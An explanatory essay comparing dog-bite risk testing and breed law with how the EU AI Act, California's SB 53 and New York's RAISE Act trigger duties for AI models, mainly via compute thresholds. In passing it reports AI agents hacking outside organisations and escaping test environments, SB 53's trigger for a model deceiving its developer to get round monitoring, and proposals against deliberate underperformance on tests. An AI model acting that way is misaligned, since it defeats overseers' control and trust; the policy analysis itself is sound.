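Suppose, for example, that 100 dogs in a population of 10,000 will one day bite someone seriously. If 80% of these dangerous dogs fail a test, but 10% of the harmless ones do too, then 80 dangerous dogs and 990 harmless dogs fail. Only 80 of the 1,070 dogs that fail, or about 7.5%, are dangerous.

In general, if *b* is the share of dogs that are dangerous (the base rate), *s* is the share of dangerous dogs that fail and *f* is the share of harmless dogs that fail, then the chance that a failing dog is dangerous is:

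*bs / (bs + (1 − b)f)*

The test is still informative. A dog's estimated risk is 1% before the test, 7.5% if it fails and about 0.2% if it passes. A 7.5% risk might justify a muzzle but hardly justifies killing the dog. The test is therefore more useful for sparing dogs that the law would otherwise destroy, as British courts do with banned types, than for condemning dogs that have done nothing wrong. But it passes 20 of the 100 dangerous dogs.

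More evidence about the same dog improves the prediction. Before the test, the odds that a dog is dangerous are 1 to 99. Dangerous dogs are eight times as likely to fail as harmless ones, so a failure changes the odds to 8 to 99. If the dog also fails a second, equally good test, the odds become 64 to 99, a probability of about 39%.

Requiring a dog to fail two tests works only if the tests' errors are unrelated. A dog that snaps because kennels frighten it will probably fail both tests if both take place in kennels. An assessor should therefore learn more from watching a dog over several weeks, on walks, at play and with visitors, than from repeating the same test. However, only 64% of dangerous dogs would fail both tests, so requiring two failures would miss the other 36%.

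A failed test is more likely to be correct for a dog with a history of incidents, because the base rate is higher. Before Multnomah County began restricting dogs with one recorded incident, about a quarter of them went on to cause another. If a quarter of the dogs tested are dangerous, about 73% of those that fail are dangerous. Most of the Multnomah incidents were not serious bites, so the figure for serious bites would be lower.

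| Dogs tested | Share of failing dogs that are dangerous | Share of dangerous dogs caught |
|---|---|---|
| All dogs, one test (1% dangerous) | 7.5% | 80% |
| All dogs, failing two independent tests | 39% | 64% |
| A group with five times the risk, one test (5% dangerous) | 30% | 80% of those in the group |
| Dogs with a previous incident, one test (25% dangerous) | 73% | 80% of those with a previous incident |

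The third row shows that knowing a category can make a test more useful even when the category would be a poor basis for a ban. The same arithmetic applies to tests of AI models, but nobody knows the base rate.

### Structured professional judgement

Hogue and colleagues want to replace provocation tests with structured professional judgement, a method psychologists use to assess whether a person is likely to become violent. The assessor works through a fixed list of evidence-based risk factors, then reaches an overall judgement about the individual. The HCR-20, a well-known guide for assessing people, has 20 such factors.

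To build a version for dogs, researchers would first define the behaviour they want to predict. Hogue and colleagues choose any bite to a person, however minor, because a dog that has bitten once may bite again and do more harm. They leave out growling and lunging. Researchers would then review the evidence on what makes bites more likely, turn it into a list of factors, such as untreated pain, and write guidance on how to recognise each one. The assessor would decide whether each factor applies to the dog fully, partly or not at all.

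Some factors are fixed, such as a dog's breed and its history of biting. Others can change, such as its health, its home and how its owner handles it. Hogue and colleagues include the second group to help the assessor suggest ways to reduce the risk as well as estimate it. A dog that is dangerous in a house with toddlers may be fairly safe with an experienced owner who lives alone, and a test in a kennel would not reveal that. Hogue and colleagues think breed bans don't work, but they still include breed as one factor among many.

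A fixed list of risk factors should make assessors more consistent and stop them from focusing on whichever factor has been in the news. But nobody has built or tested such a tool for dogs, and the studies it would draw on are mostly weak. In research on human violence, structured judgement has predicted violence about as well as statistical formulas, which are simpler to apply. The tool's developers would also have to show that it predicts bites better than a record of previous bites, which is already available for some dogs and costs much less to check.

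## What triggers duties under current AI laws

The main AI laws combine category triggers with behaviour triggers. The EU's AI Act, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act all use training compute to decide which developers must assess their models' dangers and report incidents. None of the three bans a model for its size. After a worrying test or an incident, the European Commission, the EU's executive, can take a model off the market, while the state laws mostly hold a developer to the safety plan it wrote.

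### The EU's presumption

The AI Act puts some duties on every general-purpose model, meaning one that can do many kinds of task, but reserves its safety duties for *systemic-risk models*. Under *Article 51*, a general-purpose model belongs to this class if it has "high-impact capabilities", which the Act defines as capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The European Commission can also place a model in this class by deciding that its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

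The compute threshold applies only to the first route. If training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. The Act therefore defines the class by high capability and treats compute as evidence of it. According to *Recital 111*, part of the Act's preamble, any threshold should strongly predict a model's capabilities and risks. Whether 10<sup>25</sup> meets that standard is disputed.

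The company that develops the model (its "provider" under the Act) must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. Developers plan their computing in advance, so this duty can begin before training ends. The European Commission's *Article 52* lets the provider argue in its notification that the model, "exceptionally", poses no systemic risk because of its specific characteristics. If the Commission finds the arguments too weak, the model stays classified as posing systemic risk.

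Section 1 of the Dangerous Dogs Act also contains a presumption, but an owner can dispute only whether the dog belongs to a banned type. Proving that the dog is gentle may save its life, but the dog must still wear a muzzle in public. An AI provider, by contrast, can admit that its model is far above the compute threshold and still argue that it is harmless. If the Commission agrees, the extra duties no longer apply. The EU rule therefore answers one objection to breed bans, that they ignore evidence about the individual dog.

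A provider's chance to argue that its model poses no systemic risk is only a partial answer, because the provider has to prove its case and success is meant to be rare under the Act. The most plausible candidates are probably models that have only just passed the 10<sup>25</sup> threshold. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, wrote in April that tens of models would probably pass it in the coming months. A provider whose model lags well behind the best could point out that the Act defines high-impact capabilities relative to the most advanced models. But it would still have to show that the model poses no systemic risk, and a less advanced model may be capable enough to help a criminal.

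### Designating models below the line

The Commission can also designate a model that used less compute, either on its own initiative or after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel of independent experts that advises on the Act. It must consider the criteria in an annex to the Act, which Prighter's *Annex XIII* reproduces. They include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, the compute used, and the kinds of input and output the model handles. The annex also lists results on capability tests, the model's autonomy, the tools it can use and the number of users.

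This power is meant to catch models that should be covered but fall below the compute threshold. The Commission can designate a particular model based on its test results and reach, even if the model has never caused any trouble. Dog law has no close equivalent. British ministers can add types of dog to the banned list, but not individual dogs. A Scottish council can restrict a particular dog with a control notice, but only after the dog has alarmed somebody.

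Past incidents are not among the criteria for designation. An incident could lead the Commission to look more closely at a small model, but the Commission would have to justify any designation by the model's capabilities or impact.

A provider with new and detailed reasons can ask the Commission to reconsider a designation after six months. The Act also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date. There is no confirmed report that the Commission has designated any model. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal note listed further legislation on the systemic-risk criteria among the tasks to set aside for the year.

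### Counting the compute in a modified model

The 10<sup>25</sup> figure covers all the computation used for training. Recital 111 includes the computation used to generate artificial training data and to fine-tune a model, which means refining it with further training. Counting fine-tuning raises the problem Heim and Koessler identified, which is that other companies often retrain the same model.

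The Commission dealt with that problem in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, which also indicate where the lower tier of duties begins. A model generally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10<sup>23</sup> operations and it can generate text, audio, images or video, according to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

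Under the European Commission's guidelines, a company that significantly changes the generality, capabilities or systemic risk of someone else's general-purpose AI model becomes the provider of a new model. Such a change is generally presumed when the modification uses more than a third of the compute that went into the original (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models*, 2025).

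Suppose a company downloads a model that took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train, and trains it further. The company reaches the one-third mark after another 10<sup>25</sup> operations. If it cannot find out how much compute the original took, the guidelines set the mark at a third of the relevant threshold instead, which for a systemic-risk model is about 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations.

Most fine-tuning uses far less compute than this, so most companies that adapt a model will not become providers under the presumption. A modification that uses little compute can still make a model more dangerous, for example by removing its safeguards. The guidelines call for a case-by-case assessment, so the Commission could treat that as a significant change, but the company could not be sure in advance.

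### What the EU changed in 2026

The EU amended the AI Act in July 2026 through Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, but it left the compute threshold at 10<sup>25</sup>. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the regulation, shows no change to Article 51, Article 52, Annex XIII or the safety duties for systemic-risk models. The regulation's main delays are to the rules for "high-risk" AI systems, a separate class defined by what a system is for, such as screening job applicants. Most of those rules will now apply from December 2027 or August 2028.

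The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act. The European Parliament and the national governments in the Council would normally have three months to object. Bertuzzi reported that experts and EU governments had urged an update and that the Commission had not committed to one. The internal note from February listed a review of the threshold as a priority, but no change appears to have followed.

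The amending regulation also gave more power to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. With some exceptions, the office now supervises AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, such as a chatbot. It can inspect the company's premises in the EU and order the company to give access to the system.

One addition comes closer to a flat ban. Since 2 December 2026, companies have not been allowed to sell AI systems meant for making child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies regardless of a system's size. It also covers a system with another purpose if it can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material without much technical modification and lacks reasonable safeguards. An inspector could check whether a system is covered by trying to make it produce such material,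 so this part of the ban works much like an evaluation trigger.

### What follows from a test or an incident in the EU

*Article 55*, as published by the Future of Life Institute, gives providers of systemic-risk models four extra duties. They must evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave, and assess and reduce systemic risks. They must also protect the model against theft and tampering, and report serious incidents to the AI Office.

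The Act defines a serious incident by its results, which include death, serious harm to someone's health, major damage to property or the environment, and serious disruption of critical infrastructure. A report of such an incident must reach the AI Office "without undue delay", according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, which gives no deadline in days. The report should also cover possible corrective measures. The Commission has since published a template for these reports, according to MLex's *EU provides template for reporting serious incidents involving AI models*.

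The Commission can tell a provider to reduce a model's systemic risk if its own evaluation raises a serious and well-supported concern about that risk. It can also restrict sales of the model, or have it withdrawn or recalled. No test score automatically makes a model illegal. This trigger is what Kaplow calls a standard, so a developer has to guess how bad a test result must be before the Commission steps in.

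The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information. Providers of systemic-risk models had to answer additional questions about their Article 55 duties (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

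It is less clear whether the Act covers a model that causes harm before its release. After AI agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside organisations, Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported doubts about whether the Act applies to models that escape a test environment. If it does not, a model with enough compute and capability to qualify still falls outside the Act until its provider puts it on the market.

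### California

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, including those used in fine-tuning. This threshold is ten times the EU's. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* describes the law as the first state law aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI, the most advanced AI.

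The California Legislature's bill, *Artificial intelligence models*, has no counterpart to the EU's rebuttal or designation. A developer above the threshold cannot avoid the duties by showing that its model is harmless, and no official can add a dangerous model that falls below the threshold. The category is as rigid as a list of breeds, but its consequences are much milder. The state's technology department must recommend updates to the definitions every year from 2027, but the legislature would have to adopt them.

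Every developer above the threshold must publish a report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Only "large" developers, those with more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, must also publish and follow a safety framework and assess catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as the risk that a single incident of certain kinds will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Examples include a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

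The revenue condition exists to spare companies for which the paperwork would be a heavy burden, and has little to do with danger. A small company's model can be as dangerous as a large company's if both took the same compute to train, and the small company is less able to pay for the harm. Under Shavell's theory, that lesser ability to pay is a reason for more regulation.

Under SB 53, the developer's safety framework determines which evaluation results trigger duties. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63*, the framework must include the developer's own capability thresholds for catastrophic risk and its measures for reducing that risk. The developer therefore chooses which test results matter and what it will do about them. The state can seek a penalty of up to $1 million if the developer breaks its own rules or lies about following them, but SB 53 gives no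 official the power to block a model.

SB 53 also requires large developers to send the state a summary, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The law therefore covers some models that the public cannot use, whereas it is unclear whether EU law does.

SB 53's incident trigger covers four kinds of event. Two involve death or injury, one after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's parameters and the other after the developer loses control of the model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about. The fourth, which requires no harm, is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception in a test designed to provoke it does not count. This makes SB 53 one of the few AI laws with a trigger based on propensity, because the trigger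 covers only deception that nobody asked for.

Developers have 15 days from discovering an incident to report it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Britain has no duty to report dog bites, though the Responsible Dog Ownership taskforce has asked for one. After an incident, SB 53 requires only a report. Although a dog that bites someone in Multnomah County may have to wear a muzzle, the developer of a model that injures someone in California can keep it in use unchanged unless the developer's framework or another law requires a change.

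### New York

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and a heavily amended version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) says the amended law closely follows California's in many respects. The New York law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The thresholds are again 10<sup>26</sup> operations for compute and $500 million in revenue for large developers. The earlier version defined large developers by their spending on compute, with a threshold of $100 million. The law does not apply to companies that only use, host or build on models that others developed, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

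New York requires developers to disclose incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days (Pozza, Scott and White, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can write further rules, so the duties could grow without another vote by the legislature. But the amendment cut the maximum penalties by 90%, leaving them at $1 million for a developer's first violation and $3 million for any later one (Morrison Foerster, *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*).

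### No federal law yet

The 10<sup>26</sup> figure came from an executive order President Biden issued in October 2023, which required companies training a model above that threshold to tell the federal government and share their safety test results. The order set a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, for fear that they could help someone design a pathogen. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. None of the three current laws has a separate threshold for biological models, although adding one would be a simple way to cover some small but dangerous models.

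Congress has not passed a law to replace the order or to override the states. In late 2025 Trump issued an executive order aimed at limiting state AI regulation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Enacts the RAISE Act Regulating Frontier AI Models* mentions it as part of the dispute over who should regulate AI. An executive order cannot repeal a state law, but federal lawyers can challenge state laws in court.

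Two drafts in Congress would override state AI laws. The House draft, from June, would suspend them for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Senate draft, from September, would put a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, as Stan (2026) reports in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*. Blocking would be a serious legal consequence for a model that officials find dangerous, and the two state laws have no such consequence.

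Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. In *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, Smith (2026) expects the mixture of state laws to continue but sees a chance of a federal standard. New York has prepared for one by letting its new office accept federal rules in place of the state's own incident-reporting requirements (Davis Polk, *New York joins California*).

### How the triggers work together

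Three imaginary models illustrate how the laws differ. The first took 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train and belongs to a company with $5 billion in revenue. The EU presumes it is a systemic-risk model, but it falls below the training-compute threshold in both states. The second took 2 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations and belongs to a start-up with $50 million in revenue. The EU's safety duties apply in full, while California requires a public report and notice of any incident but no safety framework. The third took only 5 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations but is exceptionally good at hacking. Neither state law covers it, and the EU's safety duties apply only if the Commission designates it or its tested capabilities match those of the most advanced models.

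If the third model then attacked a hospital, its developer would have no duty to report the attack under SB 53 or the RAISE Act, because both laws require incident reports only from developers above the compute threshold. Section 3 of the Dangerous Dogs Act, by contrast, covers a dog of any type that is dangerously out of control. Negligence or computer crime law might still apply to the attack, but a regulator could learn about it late or not at all.

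The table sets the three AI laws beside section 1 of the dog law.

| Law | Category condition | Evaluation condition | Incident condition | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Training compute above 10<sup>25</sup>, which the provider can rebut | High-impact capabilities, or designation by the Commission; later, serious concern after an official evaluation | Serious incident involving a systemic-risk model | Testing, risk reduction, security and incident reports; the Commission can restrict or withdraw the model and fine the provider |
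| California SB 53 | Training compute above 10<sup>26</sup>; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Capability thresholds that a large developer sets for itself | Critical safety incident, including some deception without harm | Public reports, and a safety framework for large developers; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk; fines |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Training compute above 10<sup>26</sup>; more duties above $500 million in revenue | Risk thresholds in a large developer's own framework | Critical safety incident | Much as in California, but incident reports within 72 hours |
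| Dangerous Dogs Act, section 1 | Belonging to a banned type | None for the ban itself; a court considers the dog's danger when deciding whether to spare it | None | Ban on breeding, sale and ownership; a dog with an exemption must wear a muzzle and lead in public |

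## How well training compute predicts dangerous capability

Training compute is still a fair guide to which AI models are among the most advanced, but it has become a worse guide to which are dangerous. Since late 2024 developers have found ways to make small models much more capable. The best-known arguments for compute thresholds mostly predate that change. The EU AI Act's threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> operations now covers dozens of models that are no longer exceptional and probably misses a few that deserve scrutiny.

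### Estimating a model's compute

Language models learn from tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For a "dense" model, meaning one that uses all its parameters on every token, a good estimate of training compute is:

*C ≈ 6 × N × D*

Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training tokens. To process one token, the computer does about one multiplication and one addition for each parameter. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more operations for each one, for a total of about six per parameter per token.

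Meta trained Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, on about 15.6 trillion tokens. The formula gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, nearly four times the EU threshold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI development, lists the same figure. Many newer models use only a fraction of their parameters on each token, and for those models *N* is the number of parameters used per token.

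Outsiders can also estimate training compute by multiplying the number of chips by their running time and speed. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b took about 2.1 million chip-hours on Nvidia H100s. At a rated speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, that comes to 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations. Chips run well below their rated speed in real training, so this model is almost certainly under the EU threshold.

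If a developer discloses too little for either method, Epoch often infers the compute from the model's test scores. When Epoch tried this on models whose compute it knew, the estimates were wrong by a factor of 2.2 on average. Qwen-2.5 72B took 7.9 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train, but Epoch estimated 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> from its scores, which would wrongly put it above the threshold. These estimates also can't be used as evidence that compute predicts ability, because the method assumes that it does.

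Epoch's list of models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP has 33 entries up to mid-2025. Only nine, none of them from OpenAI, Google or Anthropic, have a high-precision compute estimate, and eight have no figure at all. Regulators should know more than outsiders, since the EU requires providers to notify it of models above this threshold, but even developers have no standard way to measure compute. Heim and Koessler think the details of measurement hardly matter when the largest training runs grow about fourfold a year. That is reasonable for a model far above the threshold, but less so for the 22 further models that Epoch could not confidently place on either side.

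### The case for compute

Heim and Koessler argue that more training compute improves a model's predictions, that better prediction makes the model more capable, and that greater capability increases risk. They accept that all three links are imperfect. Models have become worse at some tasks as they grew, and some abilities seem to appear suddenly. Risk also depends on how many people want to misuse a model and how well society can defend itself.

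A chain of imperfect links can be weak overall. If each of the three links had a correlation of 0.8, and nothing else connected compute to risk, the correlation between compute and risk would be about 0.5, and compute would account for about a quarter of the variation in risk.

Heim and Koessler still prefer training compute to other measures as a first filter, because nobody can test a model before it exists or count its users before its release. A developer that knows a training run will be large can tighten security before the run starts, making the model harder to steal.

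Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues make much the same case in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. They also suggest that courts could treat high compute as a sign that a developer should have foreseen harm. Heim and Koessler put the cost of renting the chips at about $7 million for 10<sup>25</sup> operations and $70 million for 10<sup>26</sup>, and note that this cost falls over time, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover more small firms.

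These arguments essentially date from 2024, and some have held up better than others. Compute is still expensive, and developers can still estimate it in advance. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that the compute used to train the leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020.

The link between training compute and capability has weakened, however. The best score on Epoch's capability index, which combines many tests, rose by 14 points a year after the first "reasoning" models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for non-reasoning models. Since training compute kept to its earlier trend, much of the extra progress probably came from better ways of training and running models.

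Heim and Koessler would count only the compute used in the main training run and leave out later refinement. When they wrote, refinement usually took only about 1% as much compute as the main run. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) report in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that by mid-2025 industry observers put the later stages at 10% to 20% of the total and expected the share to grow. The EU and California count refinement, which now looks closer to right than leaving it out.

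OpenAI's small o3-mini matched the full-size o1 in mathematics and coding within months of o1's release, although Heim and Koessler had thought refinement was unlikely to let a model skip several generations of growth in compute. The largest training run known to Epoch AI, for xAI's Grok 4, used about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Yet Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that evaluators did not find Grok 4 markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.

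### How many models cross the thresholds

In July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of one model on the EU market whose developer had reported training it with more than 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, and they estimated that a handful of others had also passed that threshold. A year later, Epoch AI listed 33 models above it. Its *Data on AI Models* puts the 2024 average at roughly two new models above the threshold each month.

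By then, very few models had passed the 10<sup>26</sup> threshold used in California and New York. Grok 3 was the first that Epoch AI estimated to have passed it, in February 2025, and Claude Opus 4 probably followed. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) forecasts how quickly the number will grow, and *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, from the Centre for the Governance of AI, does the same for the EU threshold.

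| Threshold | Known models by mid-2025 | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 10<sup>25</sup> | 33, and perhaps some of 22 others | 103 to 306 by the end of 2028 |
| 10<sup>26</sup> | 2 with published estimates | About 30 by the start of 2027 (10 to 80); over 200 by 2030 (61 to 528) |

The ranges for 10<sup>26</sup> come from Epoch's pessimistic and optimistic scenarios for AI investment. A regulator's workload would probably be larger than the forecasts suggest, because Epoch counts only notable, publicly known models and treats all versions built on one training run as a single model.

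The EU's threshold is supposed to identify models as capable as the most advanced ones, which it cannot do if hundreds of models exceed it. Epoch concludes that regulators will have to either cope with many more models or raise the threshold.

### Getting more from less compute

In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated that better model designs and training methods had halved the compute needed to train a language model to a given level of performance about every eight months. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. If the halving continued at that pace, a developer could match GPT-4 in December 2026 with about 4 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations, far below the EU threshold.

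Progress in training methods also makes Epoch's compute estimates less certain. Inflection said that its Inflection-2.5 took 40% of the compute of GPT-4, which would put it at 8.4 × 10<sup>24</sup>. Epoch lists it at 10<sup>25</sup> because it scored better than its predecessor, and Epoch assumes it therefore took at least as much compute. That may be true, but better methods could also explain the higher scores.

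Efficiency gains tend to be gradual, but the compute used when a model runs, known as inference compute, can change what the same model does from one day to the next. A reasoning model works through a problem in writing before it answers, and usually does better if it can write more. This takes very little compute compared with training. GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train and 3 × 10<sup>11</sup> to run once, according to figures that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Someone could run it a million times on one problem and use only a millionth of its training compute. Those extra runs wouldn't affect whether the model meets a training threshold.

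Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which is called distillation. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek trained several small models on about 800,000 examples generated by its large R1 model. The small models acquired much of R1's skill at mathematics and coding. The EU counts the compute used to generate training data, but this adds little to the total. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens, generating them would have taken about 3 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Training the large model that R1 is built on took about 10,000 times as much.

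Tools and software around a model also add to its abilities. Heim and Koessler cite a range in which enhancements after the main training run improve performance on some tasks as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. At the top of that range, a model trained with 5 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations could perform those tasks as well as an unenhanced model trained with 10<sup>25</sup>.

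Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that developers can also split a task among dozens of small models working in parallel. Each might fall below a threshold while the whole system is as dangerous as one large model. They also imagine a highly capable agent with no secret knowledge of biological weapons working with a weaker model that has such knowledge. The danger would come from the combination, so a threshold applied to each model separately would not detect it.

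### Hooker's critique

In 2024, Sara Hooker, who then led the research arm of the AI company Cohere, concluded that fixed compute thresholds were shortsighted and would probably fail to reduce risk. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes Hooker's view that the relationship between compute and risk is "highly uncertain and rapidly changing".

Heim and Koessler replied that Hooker had raised real problems but misjudged what thresholds are for and how existing rules use them. They argued that crossing a threshold mostly leads to closer scrutiny, so compute does not have to measure risk accurately.

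Using compute thresholds to decide which models get tested is a good answer to the complaint that thresholds cover harmless models, because the tests can clear them. It does much less about dangerous models below the threshold, which may never be tested. Most developments since 2024 have made this second problem worse. The EU's power to designate small models helps only if somebody notices that one is dangerous.

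The two sides disagree less than their exchange suggests. Hooker's group at Cohere recommended thresholds that change over time, and Heim and Koessler also expect regulators to keep updating them.

### Sorting real models

A few models from 2024 and 2025 illustrate both kinds of mistake. The newest flagship models are almost certainly above 10<sup>25</sup>, but their developers seldom publish how much compute they used, so older models make better examples.

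| Training compute | Judged to have a dangerous capability, or possibly to have one | Tested and not judged to have one |
|---|---|---|
| Above 10<sup>25</sup> | Claude Opus 4 (undisclosed; speculative estimate 1.5 × 10<sup>26</sup>) | Llama 3.1 405B (3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup>); Claude Sonnet 4 (undisclosed; speculative estimate 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>) |
| Below 10<sup>25</sup> | o3-mini (undisclosed; probably below, given its small size) | gpt-oss-120b (at most about 7.6 × 10<sup>24</sup>) |

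Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make biological or similar weapons. It released Claude Sonnet 4 on the same day without those safeguards. Meta found in its tests that Llama 3.1 405B gave people no significant extra help with cyberattacks or with planning chemical or biological attacks. On this evidence, Llama and Sonnet appear to be false positives for the EU threshold.

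The false negative is o3-mini. OpenAI rated its risk "medium" for biological and similar weapons, which meant it could help experts plan how to reproduce a known threat. The case is borderline because OpenAI reserved "high" for more serious dangers. If only a "high" rating counted as dangerous, o3-mini would move to the right-hand column, next to gpt-oss-120b, which did not reach "high" even when OpenAI deliberately trained a version of it to be dangerous.

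The bottom-left cell would then be empty, but that would be weak evidence that no dangerous model falls below the threshold. Developers test their most advanced models most thoroughly, so a dangerous small model is less likely to have a published result. Nobody can calculate a false-negative rate from such selective tests, any more than from police records of suspected XL Bullies.

Specialised models are a more likely source of false negatives. Heim and Koessler report that AI tools for biology generally need about 100 times less compute than general-purpose models. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took only a few weeks to train on 16 specialised chips, according to research that Pistillo and colleagues cite. Such tools could help someone design a pathogen, but Epoch found no biology model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. A lower threshold for biology might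 not solve the problem. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute predicts these tools' abilities well, because data quality matters much more.

### Moving the threshold

The obvious fix is to change the compute threshold as AI advances. Heim and Koessler describe two ways to do this. A regulator could review a fixed threshold, or the law could define the threshold as a share, such as a tenth, of the compute used in the largest training run so far.

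Grok 4 is the largest known training run, so a threshold set at a tenth of the largest run would be 5 × 10<sup>25</sup>. Of the 25 models on Epoch's list with a compute estimate, 19 would fall below it, including Llama 3.1 405B and GPT-4o. The rule would again focus on the most advanced models, and a regulator would have far fewer to supervise.

Raising the compute threshold as larger models appear would not make the models already released any less capable. If a model can help someone make a weapon, it remains dangerous after a more advanced one appears. Raising the threshold makes sense only if tests have shown the older models to be fairly safe, or if society has learned to defend itself against them. Tying the threshold to the largest training run would also let one company's choices alter everyone else's duties. A very large but inefficient run would raise the threshold and could exempt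 smaller models that are just as capable.

Better training methods are a reason to lower the threshold instead, but a lower threshold would cover many more developers. In May 2025 Epoch knew of at least 324 models that were probably above 10<sup>23</sup>. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that efficiency gains are a reason both to lower the threshold, because smaller models become more dangerous, and to raise it, because more small companies can reach any given level of ability.

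Some researchers propose measuring "effective compute", which adjusts for better training methods much as economists adjust prices for inflation. A law could set its threshold at 10<sup>25</sup> operations at 2023 levels of efficiency. Heim and Koessler advise regulators against this for now, because there is no agreed way to calculate effective compute and companies might have to reveal trade secrets to prove their figures.

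Regulators also tend to update rules slowly. Pistillo and colleagues cite a survey in which US agencies were more likely to review a rule if the law set a clear interval for doing so. In *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) likewise propose regular reviews of the EU threshold, with continuing assessment by regulators and experts. They also propose that developers notify the Commission when committing resources to a training run.

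The Joint Research Centre (2025), the European Commission's science service, published their study that October as part of a set. Others in the set cover measures other than compute. In *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025) propose identifying the most capable models by their scores on selected tests. An expert group would oversee the choice of tests, and the method would need updating every six months. The proposal also includes measures to stop companies from deliberately underperforming on the tests.

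*A Framework for General-Purpose AI Model Categorisation* (Burden, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) addresses the earlier question of which models are general-purpose. A conference paper on the same approach, *A Framework for the Categorisation of General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes scoring a model in four areas, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, and combining the scores into one measure of generality.

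Tests like these would catch a small but capable model that a compute threshold would miss. They cannot replace compute entirely, because they need a model that is at least partly trained and so cannot trigger precautions before training begins. Generality is also different from danger, since a model can be good at many things and still be no help to a terrorist, while a narrow biology tool might help one.

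### Regulating the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment, would base regulation on the developer instead of the model. Their illustrative rule covers any developer that spends more than $1 billion a year on research and development for advanced general-purpose AI. They estimate that only five to ten American firms work at the frontier, and expect that list to change much more slowly than the models do.

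Part of their case is that training compute has become hard to define. Training runs often fail and restart from a saved copy, so lawmakers must decide whether to count the repeated work. If a model keeps learning after release, they must also decide when its training ends. A covered model might also discover a much more efficient design, which the developer then uses to train a powerful model below the threshold. Lawmakers could settle each question, but their answers might vary from state to state.

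Rules for developers also cover dangers that do not come from any one model. A company might let a foreign government steal a valuable training method, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies with banks, where a management failure can make a safe product risky overnight. By contrast, medicines seldom become more dangerous after they leave the factory, so it makes sense to approve them one at a time.

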